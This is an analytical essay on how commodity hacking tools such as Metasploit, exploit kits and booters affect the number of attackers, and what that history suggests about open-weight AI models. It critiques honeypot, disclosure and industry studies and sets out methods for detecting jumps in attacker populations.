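# Commodity hacking tools and the growth of attacker populations: what the record suggests about open AI models

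## What are commodity hacking tools?

Commodity hacking tools are programs and services that people can get from others and use to attack computers with little skill. Some are free software that both professional security testers and criminals download. Others are for rent, and some are websites where a customer enters a target and pays to have it knocked offline. These tools have circulated since the 1990s, as has the dismissive term "script kiddie" for someone who relies on them without understanding how they work. Their history is an obvious precedent for the newer worry that AI models anyone can download will give novices access to an expert attacker's knowledge.

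### How an ordinary attack works

Many attacks start from a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets someone do what its owner did not intend. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses the flaw. Once the exploit works, the attacker runs a payload, a program that carries out the attacker's goal, such as copying or encrypting files. The software's maker releases a patch to remove the flaw, but it protects only the machines whose owners install it, so an exploit can keep working long after the patch is released. Lipson (2002), in *Tracking and Tracing Cyber-Attacks*, observed that most internet users lacked the expertise to install patches promptly, if they did so at all.

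An attacker first has to find a target. Doing this by hand takes enough knowledge of networks to work out which machines are reachable and, from their replies, what software they run. This work was automated early. *Know Your Enemy* (2000), by the Honeynet Project, a group that set out decoy computers to record intruders, described tools with very few options, which a user could start and come back to several days later. The tools picked addresses at random, so a machine with nothing worth stealing was as exposed as any other.

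Getting in is the hard part, because someone has to find a flaw that the software's makers missed and write code that exploits it reliably, which takes a close understanding of how the program works. In *A “sophisticated attack”?*, Collier and Clayton (2022) said that only a tiny number of people have the skills, training and support to keep devising new attack methods. An attacker who has somebody else's exploit skips this work. By 2002, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Overview of Attack Trends*, tools were breaking into machines while scanning for them, whereas attackers had previously finished the scan first. Attackers can also get in without a software flaw. *Computer Attacks at Department of Defense Pose Increasing Risks* (1996), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, listed guessing and stealing passwords among the three methods behind most successful attacks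 on the department, and attackers were already using computers to do the guessing.

To keep access to a machine, an intruder needs the knowledge of a system administrator. They have to know where the machine keeps its records, remove the traces of the break-in and leave a hidden way back. Software came to do this work too. Lipson noted that many toolkits of 2002 routinely hid the attacker's tracks.

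Making money from a break-in takes a different sort of work than carrying it out. A thief has to find buyers for stolen data or negotiate a ransom, and then launder the proceeds. Collier and Clayton argue that most people in cybercrime end up with the skills of someone running a small business, such as marketing and customer service. Attack software helps little with this work. But many attackers want amusement or revenge rather than money, so a tool that handles the break-in does nearly everything they need.

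### One expert's skill, many users

Commodity hacking tools are based on the idea that an expert can write software that lets less skilled people carry out the same attacks. The American cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Secrets and Lies* (2000), "Only the first attacker has to be skilled; everyone else can use his software."

The book uses counterfeit money as an example. The United States had sold printing presses to the Shah of Iran, and the government that replaced him used them to forge near-perfect hundred-dollar bills. The US Treasury calculated how many bills the presses could produce and concluded that the total was too small to affect the money supply. A program that forged electronic money would have no such limit. Its author could post it on a website, and 1,000 first-time counterfeiters might have it by morning, and another 100,000 within a week.

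Schneier made those numbers up to illustrate his argument, and he assumed that everyone who gets the program uses it. The book's real example is the wave of attacks that took major websites offline in early 2000. Anyone could have carried them out by downloading and running a script, and Canadian police later arrested a fifteen-year-old boy for them. The case is good evidence that a novice with a tool could do a great deal of damage, but because there was only one culprit, it is much weaker evidence that tools produce large numbers of novice attackers.

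A quarter of a century later, Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, restated the idea as a distinction between skill, which is knowing how to do something, and ability, which is being able to get it done. For most of history a person needed skill to have ability, but computers made it possible to have ability without skill. Schneier also argues that few doctors poison people and few engineers bring down bridges, though they know how, because the long training that gives them the skill also instils a code of conduct. People who have the ability without the skill have not had that training.

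According to the essay, the number of *potential* attackers grew as hacking tools spread. In another essay, Schneier described most attackers as copycats and argued that defenders should concentrate on copycats where a population is already willing to commit the crime. If so, a tool can increase the number of actual attackers only by equipping willing people who lacked the means.

### The CERT chart

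The best-known illustration of the idea is a chart from the CERT Coordination Center, a security response team at Carnegie Mellon University that the US military's research agency founded after the first major internet worm in 1988. Lipson, who worked there, reproduced the chart in 2002. From 1980 to 2000, it shows attacks growing more sophisticated, from password guessing to tools for directing many hijacked machines at once, while the knowledge of intruders falls. Lipson attributes this to skilled attackers building toolkits that novices can use with the click of a mouse.

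Neither line appears to be based on data. The vertical axis has no units and runs only from "Low" to "High", and the source note credits CERT itself without citing a survey or set of cases. It is hard to see how anyone could have measured the average intruder's knowledge at the time, since the Defense Department's specialists thought only about 1 attack in 150 was both detected and reported. The idea was also older than Lipson's report. A 1996 GAO report included a figure titled "Attackers Require Less Knowledge as Tool Sophistication Increases", although its text attributed the department's troubles partly to the rising skill of attackers.

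GAO's title and Lipson's chart also make different claims. The title is about how much knowledge an attack requires, which could fall without anyone new taking up hacking, while the chart is about how much the average attacker knows. Experts do not forget what they know, so that average can fall only if the mix of people changes, most plausibly because novices are joining. Lipson's chart would be direct evidence that tools enlarge the attacker population (the number of people or groups carrying out attacks in a given period) if it were based on data, but it shows only what experienced people believed.

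CERT handled 6 incidents in 1988, 52,658 in 2001 and more than 73,000 in the first nine months of 2002. These are reports from victims, so they don't show how many attackers there were, and one attacker with a good tool can cause thousands of reports. The internet was also growing quickly. GAO's report put attacks on the Defense Department at perhaps 250,000 in 1995, doubling every year, while the number of internet users was more than doubling every year. On those figures, attacks grew no faster than the online population, so they could have grown that much without better tools.

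Even the rising line is open to doubt. Collier and Clayton point out that nearly everyone involved in a cybercrime gains by calling it sophisticated: the victim looks less negligent, the police have an excuse for not catching anyone, and security companies have something to sell. In 2015, teenagers stole customer records from the British internet provider TalkTalk using a method older than they were. The company described the thieves as very smart, but the regulator fined it £400,000 for neglecting basic precautions.

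### Four ways of supplying a tool

Tools reach their users in four main ways, and these differ most in whether anybody can take the tool back.

| Way of supply | What the user gets | Who can withdraw it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Free public framework, such as Metasploit | A complete copy | The maintainers can stop publishing updates, and the hosting site can delete the download. Existing copies keep working. |
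| Rented kit, such as an exploit kit | Temporary use of software that the seller maintains | The seller can end the rental. Police can arrest the seller or seize the servers, and without updates the kit loses its value as owners patch. |
| Service that does the attack, such as a booter | An account on a website | The operator can close the account. Police can seize the site, and payment or hosting companies can refuse its business. |
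| Leaked source code | A complete copy, and the means to change it | Nobody. Patches make parts of it useless, and police can pursue individual users. |

Metasploit collects exploits and payloads in one program. An exploit kit attacks the browsers of people who visit a web page, and a booter carries out denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops responding. Ransomware-as-a-service is part rental and part service. Developers supply the extortion software, affiliates break into the victims' networks, and the two share the ransoms. Affiliates have to do more than a booter's customers, because they must still get into a network or buy access from someone who has.

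Free tools also appeal to people who could manage without them. In 2008, Linux Magazine's *How hacking got easy* described how a friend had challenged its writer to produce an exploit for a newly public flaw. The writer would have tried years earlier, but now it made more sense to wait a few days or weeks for somebody to release a Metasploit module, which did happen. A count of Metasploit's users would therefore include both novices and experts who use it to save time.

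### A short timeline

- **1995:** Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema release SATAN, a free program that checks networks for known weaknesses.
- **1997:** Gordon Lyon publishes the network scanner Nmap. The CERT Coordination Center dates widespread scanning from the same year.
- **1999:** Distributed attack tools let one person direct large numbers of hijacked machines.
- **2001:** Code Red, a worm (a program that spreads by itself), infects more than 250,000 systems in nine hours.
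- **2003:** H. D. Moore releases Metasploit.
- **2006:** The first exploit kits go on sale in Russian-language forums.
- **About 2010:** Booters begin selling denial-of-service attacks to the general public.
- **2011:** The source code of Zeus, a program for stealing bank passwords, leaks.
- **Mid-2010s:** Ransomware-as-a-service takes hold.
- **2016–2017:** The author of Mirai, which hijacks cameras and home routers, publishes its code. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then releases exploits stolen from the US National Security Agency.
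- **2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and criminals soon experiment with chatbots.
- **2026:** Attackers can turn to AI agent frameworks, software that lets AI models plan and carry out a task through other programs with little human direction. The intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries warns that AI models can break into networks by themselves.

### From hobby to trade

Criminologists describe this history as a change in how people organise the work. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) begins in the 1980s with a very small number of fairly skilled enthusiasts who met on electronic bulletin boards, built their own tools and prized technical mastery. The web brought in more people during the 1990s, and the scene came to resemble a craft with apprentices. Beginners used other people's tools, understood little of them at first, and learned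 as they went. On this account, script kiddies were often people early in their training.

Toolmakers then began to sell their tools, but the tools were hard to use, so a second market grew for help with setting them up and running them. As the tools became more standard, the makers found it more profitable to sell the software and the help together as a service. Work that one hacker used to do alone split into separate trades. Some groups now sell access to computers they have broken into, others rent out networks of hijacked machines, and some operations employ low-paid staff with almost no technical skill.

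A newcomer in the 1990s who ran a script at least had to install it, and might learn something when it failed, whereas a booter's customer learns nothing and does not need to. Hughes and colleagues also find that the criminal underground seldom invents new kinds of exploit and mostly adapts what academics, security companies and governments produce. A useful advance can therefore reach criminals who could never have made it themselves.

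AI models may be such an advance. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. As with leaked code, its maker can publish a better version but cannot recall the old one. Schneier expects people to share such models as they once shared hacking tools, without the safeguards that companies build into the models they host. A script does one thing and fails when the target is not what its author expected, whereas a capable model could work out what went wrong and try something else, the part of an expert's skill that earlier tools lacked.

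Hughes and colleagues looked for signs of this in more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, and found little. Unskilled users got less from AI coding assistants than from ready-made scripts, and newcomers valued the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge. This evidence is early and describes people who were already on the forums. It doesn't show whether open-weight models could bring in many people who weren't, or whether they would come gradually, the way the online population grew in the 1990s, or all at once.

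## How would a jump in attackers show up in the data?

Nobody keeps a register of attackers, so researchers have to infer from other counts whether a tool brought in new ones, gradually or all at once. These counts include probes of a decoy computer, crimes that victims report and messages on a forum. Any of these counts can rise while the number of attackers stays the same, and most of them can barely change even when the number of attackers grows a great deal.

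### Four quantities

People who are *able* to attack have the skill and the tools to do it, but many of them never will. People who *do* attack in a given period make up the attacker population. Their attempts add up to the attack volume, and only some of those attempts become *successful attacks*. Simple multiplication links the last three quantities:

successes = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success

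Researchers who model AI risks use much the same arithmetic. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, split the yearly damage from a type of attack into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) combines the first two into a single volume of attacks, which is enough to estimate harm but doesn't show whether the attacks come from many people or from a few who attack often.

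The number of attackers is also hard to estimate. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change each factor in ransomware attacks on small businesses. The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the damage than about the chances of success, though this may be partly because a probability can't go above 1, which limits how far estimates can differ. Across nine types of attack, for which the team mostly used AI models in place of human experts, no single factor drove the increase in harm. These results, which the team calls illustrative, are a reminder that more harm doesn't have to mean more attackers.

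### The threshold model

Suppose that N people are willing to carry out some type of attack, and that it takes a skill level of s1. A tool then lowers the requirement to s0. The people it newly equips are the willing ones whose skill lies between the two levels:

newly able people = N × share of willing people with skill between s0 and s1

The number of attackers a tool adds depends on how many people who want to attack have skills between the old requirement and the new one. A tool that replaces years of training adds nobody if everyone who wants to attack either has the training already or couldn't use even the tool. A minor simplification could add thousands if many people were just short of the old requirement. Once one tool has lowered the requirement to s0, a rival that requires the same skill adds nobody, however popular it becomes.

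The requirement can drop overnight: as Collier and Clayton point out, it takes only one skilled person posting code on a forum.

The model holds N fixed, although a tool might make more people willing to attack by making an attack look more fun or more profitable. It also assumes that everyone with enough skill can get the tool. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) separates access from skill in a model of attacks on large companies. It splits the chance of completing a step into the chance that the attacker has access to the necessary capability and the chance of success given that access.

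### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 of the 100,000 people willing to attack have the skill to do it. A new tool lowers the skill required, so another 9% of the willing population can attack, bringing the total to 10,000. Assume all of them do. The 1,000 experts each make 50 attempts a month and succeed 20% of the time, while the 9,000 novices each make one attempt a month and succeed 2% of the time.

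| | Before the tool | After the tool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing people | 100,000 | 100,000 | None |
| Attackers | 1,000 | 10,000 | Tenfold |
| Attempts a month | 50,000 | 59,000 | Up 18% |
| Successes a month | 10,000 | 10,180 | Up 1.8% |

Novices are now 90% of the attackers, but they make 15% of the attempts and less than 2% of the successful ones. Someone who counted only victims would probably miss them altogether.

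Experts could produce the same 18% rise in attempts without any newcomers if each made 59 attempts a month instead of 50. Successes would then also rise by 18%, to 11,800. A rise in attempts with hardly any rise in successes therefore suggests that unskilled people have joined, but seeing this requires data on both attempts and successes, and most sources record only one. The tool might also help the experts. If it raised their success rate from 20% to 25%, they would gain 2,500 successes a month, about 14 times the novices' combined total.

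Attacks can be just as unevenly spread among real attackers. Vu, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Getting Bored of Cyberwar*, studied defacements, in which an attacker replaces a web page with a message of their own. Ten of roughly 2,800 attackers carried out 30% of the about 275,000 defacements in the first half of 2022. The example also depends on novices making few attempts, which might not hold if an AI agent worked for them.

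### Why a sudden release can look gradual

People start attacking some time after a tool makes them able to, because they first have to hear about it, get it working and find a reason to use it. Suppose, in the invented example, that 1% of the remaining novices start each month. About 90 would join in the first month and about 1,000 in the first year. The attacker population would double in a year without any one month standing out, and attempts would rise by only 2%. If the tool's makers improved it over several versions, the growth would be even more gradual, because the skill required would fall in small steps.

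According to Collier and Clayton, criminals either never use most truly new attack methods on any scale or take years to understand them well enough to do so. The exceptions are flaws in very common software that are trivial to exploit. Attackers hit very large numbers of systems within hours of the announcements of Heartbleed in 2014 and Log4Shell in 2021. That speed suggests the attackers were already watching for new flaws, since a complete beginner would need longer to get started. If so, the fastest rises in attack volume may involve the fewest new attackers.

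### Bursts, jumps and steeper slopes

A *burst* is a sharp rise that fades within days or weeks. A *jump* is a rise that is large compared with the earlier trend, happens within weeks or months, and lasts. A *steeper slope* means that the numbers grow faster from some point on, without a sudden rise.

Medical researchers have a standard method for telling these shapes apart, which Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, explain using Italy's ban on smoking in public places. The method extends the trend from before the ban and compares it with what happened afterwards. Hospital admissions for acute heart problems were 11% lower than the earlier trend implied. Applied to a hacking tool, the equation, as Lopez Bernal and colleagues' *Corrigendum* (2020) gives it, is

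$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 X_t + \beta_3 (T - T_0) X_t$$

Here Y is the number of attackers or attempts, T is the time since the start of the data, and T₀ is the date of the tool's release. X is 0 before the release and 1 after it. β₀ is the starting level and β₁ is the trend before the release, so together they give the line that the data would have followed without the tool. β₂ is the size of the jump, and β₃ is the change in slope. To model a burst, the equation needs an extra term that returns to 0 when the burst ends.

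Suppose attempts in the invented example were already growing by 500 a month. If all the novices arrived at once, β₂ would be 9,000 and β₃ would be zero. If 90 arrived each month, β₂ would be zero and β₃ would be about 90 at first, which could take years to distinguish from ordinary variation. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise researchers to decide which shape they expect before looking at the outcome, because researchers who try every shape on noisy data are likely to find one that fits by chance.

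The defacements of 2022 show what a burst looks like. On 24 February, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, defacements of Russian websites rose from nearly zero to 209. Eleven people took part, and one of them was responsible for 178. The number of attackers peaked at 22 two days later, when the number of attacks had already fallen. Within about two weeks, defacements had returned to their earlier level, and Vu and colleagues concluded from the data and interviews that the attackers had lost interest. Three months later, five people carried out 771 defacements of Russian sites in a single day, and one of them had broken into a server that hosted 760 websites. That day would look like the bigger event on a chart of attacks, though less than half as many people took part as on the day of the invasion.

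Steady growth can also be mistaken for the effect of a tool. Allodi (2017), in *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, tracked exploit sellers in a Russian criminal market from 2010 to 2017 and found that about three new sellers appeared every year. For any tool released in the middle of that period, there would be more sellers after the release than before, but the number was already rising at the same rate.

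### What each kind of data shows

| Data | What it counts | Main strength | What can change it without new attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Attempts against decoy computers | Records failed attempts, which is where most novices would appear | One person using many machines; attackers avoiding the decoys |
| Security firms' detections | Attempts that the firm's products recognise | Covers many real networks and can identify particular exploits | New customers; new detection rules |
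| Victim surveys | Attacks that people noticed and remember | Includes crimes that nobody reported | Busier attackers; greater awareness; changed questions |
| Police reports | Crimes that victims reported, and suspects | Arrests identify actual people | Publicity; easier reporting; police priorities |
| Ransom payments | Extortion in which the victim paid | Public cryptocurrency records can reveal payments that victims kept quiet | Richer victims; better backups |
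| Forum posts | What people say, ask and sell under an alias | Can show newcomers asking for help | Several names for one person; talk that leads to no attack |

Honeypots and security firms come closest to measuring attack volume, but their counts often disagree. *The Age of DDoScovery* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2024) compared ten series of denial-of-service attacks from 2019 to 2023. Two honeypot networks monitored the same kind of attack, but only a little over half of the targets in each network's data also appeared in the other's. One network recorded its highest peaks in late 2020, when the other's count was falling. Honeypots can also record a scan as an attack, and an earlier study cited in the paper found that changing the definition of an attack changed the number of targets by 15% to 45%.

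A security firm's data covers its own customers, who aren't a random sample of the internet. Four of the five series on attacks sent directly at a target rose over the period, while the series from the security company Akamai fell slightly. Akamai's customers had to own a block of internet addresses that they could reroute through its network, which excludes most small targets.

Firms also gain from alarming numbers. Hiesgen and colleagues read 24 industry reports and complained that some chose figures to convince readers that attacks were increasing. The reports also didn't compare attacks with growth in internet traffic or users, so they are as hard to interpret as the Defense Department's figures from the 1990s.

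Victim surveys and ransom payments mostly concern successful attacks, so they are poor ways to detect novices. In the invented example, the number of victims rises by 1.8% after the tool appears, which is probably less than any real survey's margin of error. Total ransom payments could double because affiliates had moved on to larger companies, even if there were fewer affiliates.

Whether victims report an attack to the police depends on what they gain by reporting it. Collier and Clayton note that losses may have to pass a certain threshold before the police will act, which encourages victims to count their losses generously. The great advantage of arrests is that each one concerns an identifiable person, whose age and skill investigators can establish. But novices are probably easier to catch than experts, so a list of convicted hackers would tend to overstate novices' share of the attacker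 population.

Forum data are the best source on who is trying to get started, but aliases are an unreliable way to count people. Vu and colleagues began their defacement study with 4,347 names and had 3,454 after correcting misspellings and merging duplicates. Researchers also can't easily tell how much business an advertiser does. Allodi found that exploits that were discussed more were more likely to appear in attacks detected by the security firm Symantec, so forum discussion has some connection with real attacks, but it is much less clear how many people carried them out.

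### False signs of new attackers

Internet addresses are an unreliable count of attackers. The Code Red worm attacked from the machines it had infected, though a single person could have released it. Addresses can also undercount people, because everyone in an office or a student residence may share one public address. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, encountered both problems when they logged visits to booters that police had seized. They also recorded a surge of about 500 automated sessions a day that lasted six weeks, and traced most of it to one access key, the code that identifies an account. On a chart, the surge would have looked like many people. The number of people involved remained unclear, because Vu and colleagues thought the key probably belonged to a reseller, who might have had many customers.

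Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn that a change in how people record events can bias a study's results, especially if it happens at the same time as the event under study. This is likely with hacking tools. When someone publishes an exploit, security firms can study it and write a rule to recognise it. Attacks that went unnoticed the week before then start to appear in their counts. The counts rise just after the release, as they would if there were more attackers, even if the same people are doing what they did before.

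Attacks that use a new tool start at zero and can only go up, even if they all come from existing attackers who switched tools. If the 1,000 experts in the invented example all adopted the tool and no novices joined, it would account for 50,000 attempts a month, but the total across all methods would stay flat. Something similar happened with targets on the day of the invasion, when defacements worldwide fell from about 1,400 to 1,000 while defacements of Russian sites rose sharply. Vu and colleagues interpreted this as existing attackers turning to Russia from other targets, although they also found some new attackers.

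### Separating a tool's effect from a trend

If a tool caused a jump, the number of attackers should rise above its earlier trend after the release and stay above it for months. A rise that began before the release is more likely to be part of an existing trend, and the tool may even have been made because its makers saw a growing market. Researchers therefore need several years of data from before the release, preferably adjusted for the number of people online.

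Timing alone isn't enough, because something else may have happened in the same month. The most awkward case is the announcement of the flaw itself, which often comes shortly before a tool that exploits it. Skilled attackers can write their own exploits from the announcement, so attacks might have risen anyway. Lopez Bernal and colleagues describe three ways to deal with such coincidences, and all of them can be adapted to hacking tools:

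- Compare attacks that the tool makes easier with similar attacks that it doesn't affect. Only the former should rise.
- Look at several releases on different dates. Researchers have done this with honeypots and the exploits in Metasploit. A rise that follows each release is hard to put down to chance.
- See what happens when the tool goes away. If police close a service and its customers can't find another, attacks should fall. This isn't possible with leaked code.

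These comparisons can show that a tool increased attacks. To show that it brought in new attackers, researchers also need to see accounts or aliases with no earlier history, many attackers who make only a few attempts, beginners' mistakes, and a success rate that falls as attempts rise. Total attacks across all methods should also go up, or the apparent newcomers may be existing attackers who switched tools. The case is stronger if sources with different flaws, such as a honeypot network and a forum, show the same growth, because a change in detection rules wouldn't bring beginners to the forum.

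Failing to find a jump in attackers is weaker evidence against one than it may seem. Two of the series that Hiesgen and colleagues studied had repeated short peaks in which attacks at least tripled. In the invented example, a tenfold increase in attackers raised attempts by only 18%, which would be easy to miss among such peaks. The increase would be much more likely to show up in records that identify separate people, such as a booter's customer accounts.

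## Did Metasploit bring a wave of novice attackers?

Metasploit probably didn't bring a sudden wave of novice attackers. It made other people's exploits much easier to use, and a 2007 honeypot study found bursts of attacks around the release of new exploits. The study judged these bursts too quick and too short to come from a crowd of beginners. But its method would have missed most beginners, so it can't rule out a slower rise in their numbers. Later research on public exploit code mostly measures how soon and how often attackers use a particular flaw, which gives little evidence of how many attackers there are.

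### What Metasploit standardised

Ready-made exploits were on the internet long before Metasploit appeared in 2003, but they were scattered and often unreliable. An exploit and its payload also tended to come as one program, so a user who wanted a different result had to rewrite part of it. Metasploit gave exploits and payloads a common format and interface, so a user could combine an exploit for the target's flaw with any compatible payload. Each new payload therefore made many existing exploits more useful.

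In *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks*, Ramirez-Silva and Dacier (2007) ran the exploits in Metasploit 2.7 with every available payload, against every combination of three decoy machines. The 132 exploits produced about 4,000 separate recordings.

Companies already sold similar software, such as Core Impact and Canvas, but Metasploit was free. Gordon Lyon, the author of the scanner Nmap, said it "simply brought this capability to the masses". Within a few years of its release, it ranked fifth among all security tools in a survey by Lyon, and no other new tool had reached the top 15.

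Metasploit's users still needed some skill. They had to find a machine with a flaw that Metasploit covered, work out which system it was running and choose an exploit and payload to match. If the exploit worked, they had to know what to do once inside the computer. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier point out that users of the easiest interface couldn't easily attack many machines, which matters for the evidence below. The command-line version was well suited to that, but somebody had to write a script to control it.

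Under the threshold model, Metasploit made attacks possible for people who could follow a menu but could not get an exploit published on its own to work. It did not add attackers from among those who could already run the scripts of the 1990s, or those who could not identify a vulnerable machine. Nobody knows how many willing people fell between these two groups.

### The 2007 honeypot study

Ramirez-Silva and Dacier wanted to measure what script kiddies were doing. They couldn't tell from an attack who had launched it, so they looked for traces of Metasploit, the tool they thought script kiddies were most likely to use.

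The traces came from Leurré.com, a network of about 50 honeypot sites in 30 countries that had been recording attacks for almost four years. Each site had three internet addresses and ran software that imitated real machines. The project sorted its records into about 150,000 clusters. Each cluster contained the attacking addresses that had behaved in much the same way towards a site, probably because the machines behind them were running the same tool.

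Ramirez-Silva and Dacier then attacked one of these sites in their laboratory with Metasploit and compared the recordings with the clusters. They looked for clusters with the same sequence of network ports (the numbered channels on which a computer accepts connections), the same number of decoys attacked and a similar number of data packets. About 19,000 clusters matched, 3,287 of them to a single exploit. Most of these were probably false matches, because any tool that contacted the same port in a similar way would leave the same trace.

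To remove false matches, they assumed that real Metasploit activity would peak around the time an exploit first appeared in Metasploit. They kept a cluster only if its busiest day in the four years fell within five days of that release. It also had to be either new at that point or unusually busy compared with the surrounding two months. This left 700 clusters.

Across the 700 combined, activity was concentrated between one day before the release and two days after it. It peaked the day after the release and had practically stopped within days. The attacks came from more than 70 countries, with 21% of the sources in the United States, and hit honeypots all over the world.

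Ramirez-Silva and Dacier had expected a few script kiddies to notice the release and spread the news, more to try the exploit, and the number of attacks to peak and then decline over several days or weeks. The data didn't show this pattern, so they concluded that the attackers were a limited number of organised people who watched for new releases, probably controlled networks of hijacked machines, and tried each exploit against as much of the internet as possible before moving on.

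### How much of the burst came from the method?

The filter would have thrown out a cluster that grew for three weeks as word got round, because its busiest day would have come too late. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier were looking for bursts, so the lack of slow rises is partly a product of their method, but they treated it as evidence about who the attackers were.

But the filter doesn't explain everything. If the busiest days of the 19,000 clusters had fallen at random over four years, about 140 would have landed in the eleven-day window, but the filter kept five times as many. It also allowed a peak on any of those eleven days, yet the activity was concentrated in about four. Some attackers probably reacted to the releases, or to something that happened at the same time, such as the announcement of the flaw. The attacks on the day before a release fit the second explanation better, since Metasploit's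 general users didn't have the exploit yet.

To check the result, Ramirez-Silva and Dacier reexamined the clusters they had rejected. They reasoned that publicity for a new version of Metasploit might revive interest in older exploits, so they accepted clusters whose busiest day fell within five days of any later release. About 1,300 more qualified, and the combined chart again had a sharp peak. This is weak support, because a cluster could match any of up to seven later releases, and chance alone could have produced as many as 960 of the 1,300 matches. The two largest spikes also came one and two days before a release, too early for its publicity to have caused them.

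Each of those spikes came from a single exploit. In the larger one, almost 230 addresses, mostly in Germany and Spain, attacked just two honeypot sites. That looks much more like one person directing a network of hijacked machines than 230 people acting independently on the same day, so it is some evidence for organised attackers.

The last check no longer required a cluster's busiest day to fall near a release, only that the cluster first appeared within two days of one. Eighty more clusters qualified, and they too showed a burst at the start. This test is fairer because a cluster could grow for weeks and still count. But each of the 80 needed at least one attack in those first few days to qualify, which guaranteed some bunching at the start, enough to matter on a chart that never rises above 100 attacking addresses a day. The earlier filters had also removed the clusters that peaked around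 the release of their own exploit. Some of the remaining clusters may have grown later, and Ramirez-Silva and Dacier suspected that any such growth came from unrelated attacks.

The more serious problem is that novices would hardly ever have hit the honeypots. The network had about 150 addresses out of roughly four billion. Someone who used Metasploit against 1,000 random addresses had about a 1 in 25,000 chance of hitting one of them, and 10,000 people doing the same would probably have left no trace. A novice with a particular victim in mind, such as a school or a rival, would have been even harder to detect. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier acknowledge that they probably saw only attacks that were part of very large scans. Those scans required the command-line version and a script, so the honeypots would have missed nearly everyone using the friendlier interface.

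The study also left out exploits that wait for the victim to connect to the attacker, because they send nothing to a honeypot. Organised criminals might test a new exploit within a day of its release, but so might curious hobbyists and security researchers, who might then lose interest just as quickly.

The study does support the claim that a small number of fast attackers used new exploits on a large scale almost as soon as the exploits were public, and sometimes before. This burst in attack volume is not evidence that new attackers appeared, nor is it good evidence that none did.

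### Does public exploit code lead to more attacks?

Researchers have since tracked thousands of individual flaws to see what happens when information about them, or code that exploits them, becomes public. Their work covers much more than Metasploit, and the earliest studies look at announcements of flaws more than at exploit code.

In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) counted attacks on 328 vulnerabilities using 14 honeypots run by the Honeynet Project and its affiliates. The counts cover nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003, mostly before Metasploit existed. They estimated that announcing an unpatched flaw led to 0.74 extra attacks per machine per day, by comparing changes in attacks on such flaws with changes in attacks on flaws that were still secret. The US National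 Science Foundation supported one of the authors.

That number is shaky because attackers used only 44 of the 328 flaws, and the average depends on three of the eight period-to-period comparisons. In one of them, most of the apparent effect comes from a fall in attacks on secret flaws. In another, the published table shows attacks on announced flaws dropping from 2.24 to 0.28 a day but lists the change as a rise of 1.96. With the sign corrected, the average effect would be about 0.25 attacks a day, too small to distinguish from zero given the study's margin of error. A separate regression put the effect of an announcement at about 0.11.

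Arora and colleagues also tested whether attacks were more common when exploit code was available, and found no significant difference. This is very weak evidence about the effect of exploit code, because their model already had separate terms for almost all of the attacked flaws, and they report that the exploit-code term identified only one. They also counted written explanations of how to exploit a flaw as "code".

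*The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013) used far more data. A US security company provided alerts from 2006 and 2007 from the intrusion detection systems of 960 client firms, which watch a network for signs of attack. The paper compared 532 vulnerabilities announced on a public forum with 669 disclosed only through channels that give the software's maker time to prepare a patch.

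Attacks on the publicly announced flaws spread about 12 days sooner and reached slightly more firms. Ransbotham and Mitra report that the risk of a first attack on a given day was 49.7% higher, but that figure is the raw coefficient from their statistical model, and the usual conversion gives an increase of about 64%. Yet the volume of attacks was about 3.6% lower. They suggest that an early announcement leads both attackers and defenders to act sooner, so attackers find fewer open targets and give up.

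Ransbotham and Mitra returned to the question in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015). In a summary for the LSE Business Review, they wrote that the total number of attacks was about the same for both kinds of announcement, but attacks on the publicly announced flaws started and ended sooner. This suggests that publicity affects the timing of attacks more than their number. However, the firms were all paying for professional protection, and the pair thought that attackers might turn to organisations that weren't.

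In Ransbotham and Mitra's data, attacks spread faster and further when a signature, the pattern a security system uses to recognise an attack, was available from the day of the announcement. They suggest that attackers learned from the signatures, but the attacks may only appear to have spread more because security systems could recognise them from the start.

The largest effects come from research that Kenna Security commissioned from the Cyentia Institute, a data analysis firm. Kenna sold software that helped companies decide which flaws to fix first, so it stood to gain from showing that a few flaws matter much more than the rest and that public exploit code helps identify them. Much of the attack data came from Fortinet, a maker of security equipment.

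Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6* followed 473 vulnerabilities published in 2019 that attackers had exploited by mid-2020. Sensors recorded the first attack before any exploit code was released in 21% of cases, and within two days after the release in another 3%. By a month after the release, attacks had begun in 56% of cases. This is much slower than the surge that Ramirez-Silva and Dacier found, but the results are compatible because that study's main filter discarded exploits that attackers took up slowly.

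Most of the 473 flaws were never widely attacked. For each of three-quarters of them, fewer than 1 in 11,000 organisations detected attacks. The share was 1 in 100 or more for only 6% of the flaws. The counts also include some attacks that companies staged against themselves as tests.

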